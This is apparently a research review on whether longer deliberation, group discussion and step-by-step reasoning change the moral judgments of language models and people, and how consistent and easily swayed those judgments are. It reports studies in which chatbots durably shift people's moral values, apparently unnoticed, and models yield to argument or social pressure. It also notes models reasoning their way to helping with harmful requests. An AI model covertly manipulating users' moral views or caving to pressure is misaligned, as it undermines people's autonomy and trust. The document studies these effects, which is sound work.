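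Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Different researchers have attributed this to more rational discussion, less stress, or a feeling of connection between members. The most recent human study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite separated three possible causes: caring more about consequences, caring less about moral norms, and being less reluctant to act. Only the first explained the shift in people.

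For models, the explanation is unclear. The researchers used the same method, which includes cases where the beneficial act breaks a norm and cases where it respects one. Averaged over all the models, groups became more approving only when the act both did the most good and respected the norm, which resembles the human pattern. But GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a norm when doing so had the best outcome. Llama 3.3 did too, but it also grew more favourable to some acts with the worst outcomes. That second change is hard to explain as concern for the greater good, and Llama groups may simply have become more lenient. In the wartime discussion, the two copies repeatedly call for empathy and understanding towards the parent. However, general leniency should also have raised the ratings for impersonal dilemmas, and those ratings did not rise.

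The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire that measures two parts of utilitarian thinking separately: equal concern for everyone, and willingness to harm some people to help others. The paper's text reports that groups showed more equal concern, but its results table seems to show the opposite, with lower scores for equal concern in five of the six models and higher scores for willingness to harm in five of the six. Either the text or the table must have the sign reversed. The discrepancy matters because many people would welcome a more impartial AI system, but few would want one that is more willing to harm some people to help others.

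Features that predict utilitarian judgments in people, such as emotional or abstract language, did not explain the models' shift either.

### More reasoning by a single model

The group experiment doesn't show how longer reasoning affects a model working alone. Madur compared thinking mode with instant answers and found that few verdicts changed, but used only a light thinking setting. Studies published in 2026 have begun to vary the amount of reasoning more systematically.

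*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether models put protecting a particular subject ahead of the physical consequences of a choice. It used the same 285 prompts at each level of thinking effort, with four fresh answers per prompt. More effort made several models less likely to put the subject first, but there was no steady trend across all models. The content of the reasoning had a more predictable effect than the amount. When the researchers inserted reasoning that gave priority to protection, models became more likely to choose it.

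*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates the effect of content from the effect of length more directly. It studies models that may do something they judge to be wrong. Before acting, a model either reasoned about what was at stake or restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. Both tasks had a limit of 512 tokens, and the researchers forced an answer at the end of each. Two models showed a gap between judgment and action, and in both, moral reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its own judgment than restating the situation did.

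In OLMo-3, one of these two models, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect. OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit in only 8 per cent of attempts, so its result mostly concerns interrupted reasoning. Llama-3.1, the other model, finished in 90 per cent, and as few as 64 tokens changed its behaviour. Deliberation made models less likely to violate a norm they accepted, so it didn't lead them away from common morality as the group discussions may have done. The experiment can't show what thousands of tokens would do.

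### Separating length from its companions

The group and solo conditions in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment differed in several ways. A group produced far more text than a solo model, and its members read arguments and ratings from other copies. The instructions also asked the group to reach a consensus and told members to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. The solo instructions did neither and asked for only one argument. Adding a condition in which a solo model deliberates at length would show how much of the shift a model could produce without input from other copies.

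| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| More text of any kind | A short solo argument, and the same argument plus a long restatement of the facts |
| More moral reasoning | A long restatement of the facts, and an equally long moral argument |
| Discussion | A long solo argument, and a group discussion of the same total length |
| Prompt wording | A discussion that aims at consensus, and one that doesn't |
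| Training | The same model before and after a particular kind of training |

Suppose the average rating for pushing the man is 3.0 after a short solo argument, 3.1 after the long restatement, 3.5 after a long solo argument and 3.6 after a group discussion. Of the total shift of 0.6 points, extra text would account for 0.1, moral reasoning for 0.4 and discussion for 0.1. If the average after the long solo argument were also 3.1, discussion would account for 0.5 of the 0.6 points.

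The experimenter has to set the length of deliberation, because a model may otherwise write more about harder cases, as it seems to do on other kinds of question. Other settings also have to stay fixed. In *HireWatch* (2026), a test of whether models comply with US employment law, turning on thinking for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also raised its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 1, so the researchers could not attribute the difference in its behaviour to thinking alone.

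If every dilemma in a test involves a sacrifice that most people reject but that does more good than harm, a shift towards utilitarian judgments looks the same as a general tendency to approve of whatever the scenario describes. Adding sacrifices that do more harm than good would separate the two, since only a model with that general tendency would become more accepting of them. Adding sacrifices that most people already accept would show whether a model is moving away from common morality or just towards the option that does more good overall.

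Training is the hardest cause to isolate, because companies rarely release models that differ in only one respect. It could matter a great deal, since researchers found in 2025 that some models trained on mathematics or code reason their way to helping with requests they recognise as harmful. The group experiment allows one useful comparison, between the reasoning model QwQ and Qwen2.5, the model it was built on. The two shifted by almost the same amount, 0.69 and 0.68. Learning to write long chains of thought apparently did little to change how far that model shifted in a group, though Qwen3, the other reasoning model, shifted considerably further.

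## Whether longer deliberation makes moral judgments more consistent

Deliberation could change a moral judgment and also make it more consistent. For example, a model that accepts more sacrifices after a long discussion might also accept them every time, however the user describes the case. Many people who favour longer reasoning hope for this consistency.

### Five kinds of consistency

An experiment usually measures only one or two of the things that "consistent" can mean.

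| Kind of consistency | What changes | Example, using the footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| On repetition | Nothing | The same question a week later |
| Across rewordings | The words but not the meaning | "Is it permissible to push him?" and "May one push him?" |
| Across irrelevant details | A fact that shouldn't matter | The man is a citizen, or an immigrant |
| Across ways of asking | The instructions | Verdict first, or explanation first |
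| Between models | The judge | Two companies' models answer the same question |

Consistency when the same question is repeated is the baseline for the next three kinds of consistency. Agreement between models is different, because two models can disagree even if each is consistent. Changes of ethical framework within a single chain of reasoning should also be treated separately, because some arguments require them.

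### How stable people's judgments are

In one online experiment, 288 people, nearly all of them British, read six dilemmas about killing one person to save five. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in the story should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. An earlier study with five dilemmas found the same figure. On the average dilemma, 49 per cent of people changed their rating and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint. Those who crossed it moved by an average of 3.6 points, so these were not just small shifts around the midpoint.

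Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about these dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general moral questionnaires. The dilemmas deliberately set one moral concern against another, which might have made judgments about them unusually unstable.

Few of the people in the online experiment seem to have changed their verdicts for a good reason. A considered change should usually last, but when 241 of them returned for a third round, those who had changed before were more likely to change again. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test changed sides slightly less often, but participants who enjoy thinking did so slightly more often.

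Experimenters have usually tested rewordings by giving each version to a different group of people. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that this method can't accurately estimate the effect. Suppose 50 per cent of one group accept an act under one wording, and 40 per cent of a second group accept it under another. Anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent of people might answer the two versions differently. The researchers therefore tested four kinds of framing effect on the same people, and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence that some moral judgments are unreliable.

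### Reflective equilibrium

The best reason to expect deliberation to help comes from a method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with their judgments about particular cases and the general principles that seem to explain them. Where these conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until everything fits together.

Suppose someone thinks it right to divert the trolley and wrong to push the man, but also believes that one should always save the most lives. They have to give up one of these beliefs. They might accept pushing, or adopt a new principle that forbids using a person's body as a means of saving others. They might then test the new principle on a variant called the loop, in which the side track leads back to the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits someone on the side track and stops.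 The principle forbids this too, so anyone who holds it but thinks diverting the trolley is permissible here has another conflict to resolve.

Someone who has worked through cases in this way should judge more consistently when a case is reworded or its irrelevant details change, because the man's nationality and the phrasing of the question don't affect how a principle about using people as means applies. There is less reason to expect people to agree with one another, since two people who start from different judgments can each reach a settled set of beliefs and still disagree.

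A chain of thought about a single dilemma does only a small part of what is needed to make moral judgments consistent. If a researcher presents each case to a model in a new conversation, the model can't compare its verdict with those it gave on the other cases, though it can think of other cases to compare. Any gain in consistency has to come from the principles and comparisons it happens to produce while reasoning about that one case.

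### The same model with thinking off and on

Madur tested this most directly, with 100 scenarios and five models. Fifteen scenarios were trolley problems, 25 were about values such as loyalty and authority, and 10 were about current controversies such as predictive policing. The other 50 were reworded pairs and sets of three that vary a personal trait. The prompt asked for a verdict, a yes-or-no judgment, a confidence rating, an ethical framework and a short explanation, in that order. Madur collected three answers to each scenario in each mode and compared the majority answers.

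| Model | Average reasoning tokens, thinking on | Verdicts changed | Framework labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

More reasoning didn't always mean more changes. Gemini used six times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts.

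Chance explains some of these changes. Suppose a model accepts an act 80 per cent of the time. If it is asked three times, its answers will disagree 48 per cent of the time. If it is then asked three more times in the same mode, the majority verdict will change 19 per cent of the time. The least stable combination of model and mode gave varying verdicts on 7 of the 100 scenarios. At these rates, chance would change about three majority verdicts. Chance could therefore explain a change in 1 per cent of verdicts, but probably not in 9 per cent. Framework labels varied on as many as 22 scenarios, so chance might change eight or nine labels.

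Framework labels also had more room to change than verdicts, because there were six possible labels and only two possible verdicts. The labels may not describe the reasoning well either. Madur searched the models' reasoning for words typical of each framework and checked whether the framework whose words appeared most often matched the label. It matched at least 90 per cent of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen3.5. The figure was 58 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 24 per cent for Claude, although only 25 of Claude's 286 reasoning texts contained any of the words.

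With thinking on or off, every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least 9 of the 10 reworded pairs. Claude and DeepSeek were each consistent on one fewer pair with thinking on, and the other models' scores didn't change. On personal traits, the number of inconsistent sets of three fell with thinking on from 3 to 1 out of 10 for DeepSeek, and from 2 to 1 for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. Claude and Gemini stayed at 1. Madur calls this a substantial reduction and recommends thinking mode where fairness matters, but the total improvement was only four sets across three models.

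To measure agreement between models, Madur used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when the models always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with thinking on.

With thinking off, the five models were unanimous on 79 of the 100 scenarios and divided on 21. On those 21, turning thinking on raised the average number of model pairs in agreement from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. A four-to-one split leaves six pairs in agreement and a three-to-two split leaves four, so the average of 5.4 means that a single model dissented in about 15 of the 21. But thinking also turned four of the 79 unanimous scenarios into four-to-one splits. Over all 100 scenarios, it reduced the number of disagreeing pairs from about 97 to about 85 out of 1,000, so the overall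 figure hardly moved.

Even the gain on the disputed scenarios may not be real. Madur selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them with thinking off. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so a second round with thinking off would probably have shown some improvement too. The unanimous scenarios could only get worse. The gain had a p-value of 0.026, but the study included about 20 comparisons, and the simplest correction for that many would require a value below 0.0025. Madur acknowledges that the gain isn't significant after such a correction.

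One independent researcher did the study and wrote the scenarios without having ethicists check them. Many of the scenarios are famous, so the models may have memorized the standard answers, in which case thinking would change little.

### Everyday dilemmas, retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, instead of textbook cases. People on the forum describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. A model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 preserved the core conflict. Four other models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5, judged whether the fault lay with the poster, the other person, both or neither,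 or whether they needed more information.

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (any disagreement among three runs) | 8.3% |
| Surface details, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A sentence that invites blame or sympathy | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

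A change in judgment is hardest to interpret when it follows a sentence inviting blame or sympathy, because that sentence can add relevant information, such as that the poster has behaved this way before.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had no more effect than repetition, but their comparison understates the effect of edits relative to repetition. They counted any disagreement among three repeated runs as a change, but counted an edit as changing the verdict only if the one new answer differed from the majority of earlier ones. If repetition were measured the same way as edits, it would flip roughly 3 to 6 per cent of verdicts. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model under repetition, with disagreement among runs in 3.9 per cent of cases, but surface edits flipped 7.3 per cent of its verdicts.

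The effect of point of view is also hard to interpret. Retelling a post in the third person flipped 27.3 per cent of verdicts, but retelling it in the first person flipped 21.3 per cent, even though people normally write these posts in the first person already. The first-person version mainly removed the forum's slang, and it came with different verdict options, such as "in the wrong" instead of the forum's ruder label. Much of the apparent sensitivity to point of view may therefore be sensitivity to the wording and the verdict options.

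Asking a model to explain before giving its verdict makes it deliberate first, but this changed barely more verdicts than moving the same instructions to another place. The changed verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the reasoning itself made a difference. Models put all the blame on one side 67 per cent of the time when they explained first, compared with 71 per cent when they gave the verdict first.

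The figures for different ways of asking come from 100 original posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were evenly divided among the four kinds of blame. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other person, and those were the most stable, so a representative sample would probably have shown fewer flips. The 55 per cent figure is even less reliable, because models given no instructions wrote free-form advice, which another model had to sort into the five categories. In a small check, the sorting model's choices matched those of two human raters only about half the time.

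### Reasoning models and re-checking

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ and Claude with extended thinking) on 1,200 posts and rewrites, again balanced by verdict. The models changed their verdicts 19.4 per cent of the time, from 17.2 per cent for o3-mini to 22.9 per cent for QwQ. Deliberation didn't stop changes in presentation from affecting their verdicts, but it might have reduced the effect. The 19.4 per cent rate is higher than the 12.4 per cent average for rewrites in the main experiment, which used an easier mix of cases, and a little lower than the 22 to 28 per cent for switching between structured ways of asking. Most of the models also differed from the four in the main experiment, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberation as Madur's could.

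The researchers then used another model to identify re-checking, such as testing a conclusion against the facts or reconsidering a first leaning, in 9,831 reasoning texts from the three models that reveal them. Re-checking appeared in 45.8 per cent of the texts. Verdicts agreed across all three ways of asking 37.9 per cent of the time when re-checking appeared under all three, compared with 76.2 per cent when it appeared under none.

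Verdicts may agree less often where models re-checked their reasoning because those cases are harder, rather than because re-checking unsettled the verdicts. Suppose half the cases are easy, with 80 per cent agreement, half are hard, with 30 per cent agreement, and re-checking changes neither figure. If models re-check 10 per cent of the easy cases and 85 per cent of the hard ones, agreement will be about 35 per cent where they re-checked and 73 per cent where they didn't. Even if re-checking raised agreement by 5 points in every case where models did it, agreement in those cases would still be much lower than in the rest.

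There is good evidence that models re-check their reasoning more on difficult scenarios. When one model re-checked its reasoning about a scenario, the others did so 85.2 per cent of the time, far more often than if each had re-checked at random. Different models also agreed with one another much less on the heavily re-checked scenarios. Difficulty may not explain QwQ's results, because it saw the same cases as the other models but re-checked often and flipped its judgments most. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe it as going back and forth without settling on a conclusion. But QwQ differs from the other models in many ways besides how often it re-checks. A better test would run the same model on the same cases, requiring re-checking in some runs and preventing it in others.

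### Training a model to reason

Unlike turning thinking on, training an ordinary model to reason changes the model itself and could alter its moral verdicts. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on six kinds of behaviour, including moral judgment. For short moral questions, they had the models label 1,000 scenarios from the public ETHICS collection "wrong" or "not wrong". In one scenario, someone tells a frightened little brother that the dentist is going to hurt him.

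All three groups of reasoning models scored below the ordinary models' average accuracy of 59.1 per cent. But that average covers five ordinary models, and none of the three groups has a counterpart for all five. Comparing the reasoning models only with their own counterparts changes the result considerably.

| How the model learned to reason | Accuracy of ordinary counterparts | Accuracy of reasoning models | Refusals by reasoning models |
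|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked examples of reasoning | 59.6% | 25.7% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning (rewards for good answers) | 77.5% | 53.3% | 16% |
| Imitating a stronger reasoning model | 53.4% | 52.5% | 32% |

Models that imitated a stronger reasoning model lost less than a point on average. The figures in the first row need particular caution. Accuracy covers only the questions a model answered, and the smallest model in that group answered none, so it has no score. Random guessing would get about 50 per cent on these questions, so a score of 25.7 per cent suggests a strong lean towards one answer, or a problem with reading the answers, as well as any loss of moral judgment.

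The cleanest comparison is between an ordinary version of Qwen3-4B and two versions that reason before answering and hardly ever refused. Without examples in the prompt, the reasoning models scored 37 and 51 per cent, while the ordinary model scored 82. Adding five solved examples reversed the ranking, with the reasoning models scoring 88 and 96 per cent and the ordinary model 58. These are small models, and Kini and colleagues measured agreement with the collection's answers, which is only indirect evidence of consistency.

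### Consistent but wrong

Inconsistency limits how accurate a judge can be. If two versions of a case deserve the same verdict and a model gives them different ones, at most one of its verdicts is right. If f is the share of cases in which this happens, then:

average accuracy ≤ 1 − f/2

A model that flips in 24.3 per cent of cases can be right at most 88 per cent of the time. Eliminating the flips would remove that limit but would not guarantee any level of accuracy.

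Reflective equilibrium has the same limitation. The person in the trolley example could restore consistency by accepting the push or by giving up the principle of always saving the most lives, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either choice. Agreement between models proves little more, since models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes.

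## Whether step-by-step reasoning makes moral judgments easier to sway

Being easy to sway is a fault only when the influence is a bad reason to change one's mind. A judge who never changed a verdict would be consistent, but no argument could correct them. Step-by-step reasoning could plausibly help, by giving a person or a model more chances to notice that an argument is weak, or hurt, by giving a misleading suggestion more steps to influence.

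### Good reasons and manipulation

On factual questions, researchers can tell a correction from a mistake because they know the answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had language models argue about multiple-choice exam questions. They counted only the questions that the model under pressure had first answered correctly, so any switch to its opponent's answer was a mistake.

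Moral questions seldom have an agreed answer. If a model first judges that destroying habitat is wrong, then changes that judgment after reading the wild-animal argument, people will disagree about whether the change was an improvement or a mistake.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details about consequences, emotions or relationships to moral dilemmas, and nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break a moral rule. Some of these shifts may be justified, because some added details are good reasons to break the rule. If breaking a promise would save a life, for example, most people think one should break it. Comparing the models with people doesn't settle which shifts are justified, since people are open to bad influences too. People and models also responded most to different kinds of detail, and a model that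 agreed with people about the plain dilemma didn't always react as they did to the longer version.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using influences that nobody would defend as reasons, such as the order in which two cases are presented. They can also apply the same pressure in opposite directions. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups of people to save from death. In some trials they added a sentence saying the user would prefer to save one group, and in others they changed the sentence to name the other group. A model that follows the user both times is responding to the user's wishes, regardless of which group it ought to save.

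Even then, a low score isn't always better. Blandfort and colleagues point out that a model which resists pressure to discriminate but yields to pressure against its own bias may be preferable to one that responds equally to both. Similarly, a model that changes its verdict after 30 per cent of good arguments and 10 per cent of bad ones is a better judge than one that changes after 5 per cent of both, because only the first model's changes depend on the quality of the argument. Yet given equal numbers of good and bad arguments, the first model changes its verdict four times as often. To calculate these percentages, someone has to decide which arguments are good.

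### Philosophers and the order of cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether professional philosophers are less swayed than other people by the order in which they see moral cases. They used trolley problems, cases of moral luck (e.g. one drunk driver kills someone and another, equally drunk, gets home without harming anyone), and cases comparing active with passive harm (e.g. snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own). The order of the cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's.

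The order in which people read a pair of cases usually changed their verdict on one case more than on the other. For example, it affected verdicts on diverting the trolley more than verdicts on pushing the man off the footbridge. People who read the footbridge case first were more likely to judge the two acts alike, perhaps because they had just condemned one way of killing one person to save five and then saw that diverting the trolley was another way of doing so.

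The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect of saving them. This doctrine justifies treating the two trolley cases differently, so someone who has just judged them alike has less reason to accept it. The evidence about principles is weaker than the evidence about verdicts. Order affected whether philosophers endorsed double effect and a principle about moral luck, but not a principle about acts and omissions, which was the only one of the three it affected among non-philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves later called this evidence tentative.

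If the effect is real, the arbitrary order of two cases can affect conclusions much later in a chain of moral reasoning. The order changes a verdict, the verdict changes a principle, and the principle becomes a premise in a later argument about a different subject. The wish to be consistent may help cause the effect. Someone who adjusts the second verdict to match the first is doing part of what reflective equilibrium recommends, but would have reached different verdicts by starting with the other case.

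In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley-type cases in random order on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), then chose between policies for two disasters. In one, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise would save nobody. Some participants read the same options in terms of how many people would die, a wording that typically makes people prefer the gamble.

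Half of the participants were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, other versions of each case and other ways of describing it, and the website made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These instructions came close to warning them about the influences being tested. Yet reflection reduced neither the effect of order nor the effect of wording, and philosophers did no better than the comparison group. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or who said they already had stable opinions about them, were no less affected. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the findings.

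Fifteen seconds is a short time, although participants could take longer. The others were also free to reflect, so the two groups may not have differed much in how hard they thought. The result shows that a prompt to reflect doesn't protect people from these influences, but not whether a week of work on the same cases would. There was also no sign that reflection made anyone easier to sway.

### Chatbots that argue with people

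Two studies from 2026 tested whether conversation with a chatbot changes people's moral views, and whether the change lasts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian principles. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them a third time, without a chatbot.

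The researchers scored each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately, so one could rise without the other falling. Talking to either the deontological or the utilitarian chatbot strengthened the matching inclination and did not weaken the other.

| Inclination | Difference between the groups just after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 |
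| Utilitarian | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen person from the deontological chatbot's group would have a higher deontological score than a random person from the other group about 74 per cent of the time. For a difference of 0.53, the figure is about 65 per cent. These are large effects for short conversations, which averaged about two and a half exchanges per person per dilemma (6,106 in total).

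People judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some of the lasting difference could come from remembering their earlier conclusions. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this effect. In their second experiment, the shifts in moral inclination carried over to how people evaluated social and political policies, which memory of particular dilemmas wouldn't easily explain.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Each person discussed four scenarios with this chatbot and four with another that kept to non-moral topics.

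When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 when 47 of the participants returned 14 to 16 days later. When it argued for strictness, ratings from 26 people rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and later to 4.67. According to the abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

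The persuasive chatbot moved people's ratings towards or past the middle of the scale, whichever direction it argued in. Some of this shift could have happened without persuasion, because high and low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this, because the ratings before them already averaged about 5.5, near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also infer that people didn't notice the persuasion, because participants rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still find it as likeable and convincing as a neutral one.

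At least some of the influence in Lyu and colleagues' study didn't move people towards the truth. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a chatbot, so where the two frameworks give opposite verdicts on a dilemma, the chatbots can't both have been leading people to the right one. Each may still have offered good reasons, but only for one side, which is an effective way to make someone overlook a consideration. However, neither study compared people who had a long time to think about the chatbot's arguments with people who had less.

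### Models after long conversations

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after a conversation or a reading task. The conversations covered 30 moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let street artists perform loudly without a permit for amplified sound, and 30 requests that a model might refuse for safety reasons. In debates, two models began with opposing views and tried to persuade each other over ten rounds.

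| Model | Stated positions that changed after debate | Actions that changed after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

The figures combine moral dilemmas with safety requests, and Claude's rate of change is low partly because it often refused the safety requests. The researchers also chose cases on which models disagreed, which are probably less settled than most. A model that tossed a coin each time would change its position in half of the cases, so GPT-5's 54.7 per cent could mean that the debates persuaded it or just that they left it undecided. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts and research, without having to consider changing its own mind, GPT-5 changed 72.7 per cent of its stated positions, which is too many for indecision to explain.

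In the dilemma about the artists, the model had to imagine being the city official and describe what it would do, and another model judged which side that action favoured. The column for actions could therefore be recording a further statement, made from a different point of view. Even so, Claude's actions changed much more often than its stated positions, so a developer who monitored only the stated positions would have missed many of the changes.

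Geng and colleagues also varied the length of these one-sided conversations with GPT-5 and Claude from two to ten rounds. The models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing throughout the conversation. Longer conversations contain more arguments, more repetition and more text, so this result doesn't show which of these changed the models' actions.

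A separate task suggests that specific reasons weren't always responsible for models changing their answers. Models read long political texts and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers. The researchers then hid the sentences most closely related to each question. This should have weakened the effect if those sentences had supplied the reasons, but it made no consistent difference. The models may have adopted a book's general political outlook, although the rest of the book can also contain indirect arguments for a position.

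### Nearby views and distant ones

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, measured how much models change their answers when an opposing view is close to their own and when it is far away. They gave eight models 78 dilemmas, with answers on a seven-point scale from a strong preference for one option to a strong preference for the other. They then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for a point on the other side of the scale, 1 to 6 points from its original answer.

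The models' average answers moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards the view being argued for when it was at most 2 points away, but only 7 to 24 per cent when it was at least 4 points away. The drop was significant in five of the eight models, while DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted distant views more readily than near ones. To check whether worse arguments for distant views explained the drop, Wang and Koch had another model rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity without showing it the distances. Taking those ratings into account made little difference.

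A view far from one's own may be correct, and distance alone doesn't show that it's wrong, but some resistance is reasonable. Someone confident that the answer is 2 should think 7 is less likely to be right than 4, so an equally good argument for 7 should convince them less. Karnofsky's advice to demand more from arguments for strange conclusions rests on the same idea.

This kind of resistance could fail if someone argued for the distant view in small stages. Nobody has tested this, but the percentages allow a rough calculation. If a model's view is at 2 and it reads an argument for 7, closing 15 per cent of the gap moves it to 2.75. Suppose instead that it reads five arguments in turn, each for a view 2 points beyond its current one but none beyond 7, and closes 40 per cent of each gap. It would move 0.8 points at each of the first four steps and slightly less at the last, ending at about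 5.9. The calculation assumes that each new view becomes the starting point for the next argument.

Five arguments have an obvious advantage over one, so a fairer comparison gives the direct approach five attempts as well.

| Arguments read | Each argues for 7 and closes 15% of the gap | Each argues for a view 2 points further on and closes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 3.39 | 3.60 |
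| 3 | 3.93 | 4.40 |
| 4 | 4.39 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 4.78 | 5.92 |

The first argument has almost the same effect either way, because 15 per cent of 5 points is nearly as much as 40 per cent of 2. The small stages have a larger effect only later, and the table probably overstates the difference. As the model gets closer to 7, an argument for 7 should close a larger share of the gap. If the share rose to 25 per cent once the gap was below 4 points, the direct approach would reach about 5.5. Most of the danger would then come from the number of arguments, and arranging them in small stages would add little.

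Another of Wang and Koch's experiments bears on whether a new view becomes the next starting point. They falsely told models that their previous answer had been a different number. Three older models usually accepted this, and GPT-4o preferred the false answer to its real one 90 per cent of the time. In five newer models, the rate was between 12 and 42 per cent. When the researchers then argued for the model's original view, seven of the eight models kept 26 to 47 per cent of the false answers. A new view can therefore become the next starting point, but often doesn't. Geng and colleagues' finding that stated positions level off early is also a reason to doubt that a fifth argument would move a model as far as the first.

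Models can also be swayed by how many other models disagree with them. Wang and Koch put a model in a group with three copies of itself and assigned the copies positions to argue from. When all three opposed it, the five more capable models gave way in 41.5 per cent of trials and the two less capable ones in 91.5 per cent. A single ally made a large difference, and three of the more capable models were most confident in their original answer when one copy supported them and two opposed them. The number of copies on each side is not evidence of who is right, especially when researchers have assigned their positions.

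### Dilemmas that get worse in stages

*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing gradual escalation, with a collection of 3,302 five-stage dilemmas. In an illustrative example, someone desperate for money finds a wallet and must decide whether to return it. A stranger who doesn't seem to recognize the wallet then claims it, and finally threatens the finder with a knife. At every stage the model chooses between two actions, with the earlier stages and its own earlier choices still in view.

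Wu and colleagues labelled each action with the value it served, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and measured how often nine models chose each value when it was available. A score of 0.5 means a model always chose the value, and −0.5 means it never did. Scores for care stayed between 0.13 and 0.24 throughout, while scores for other values changed more. Between the first stage and the last, Gemini's score for fairness rose from 0.026 to 0.182, and GPT-4o's score for liberty moved closer to zero, from −0.232 to −0.164. The researchers conclude that models keep the direction of their preferences and change only the strength, but their figures for sanctity include reversals, such as Claude's change from 0.02 to −0.083.

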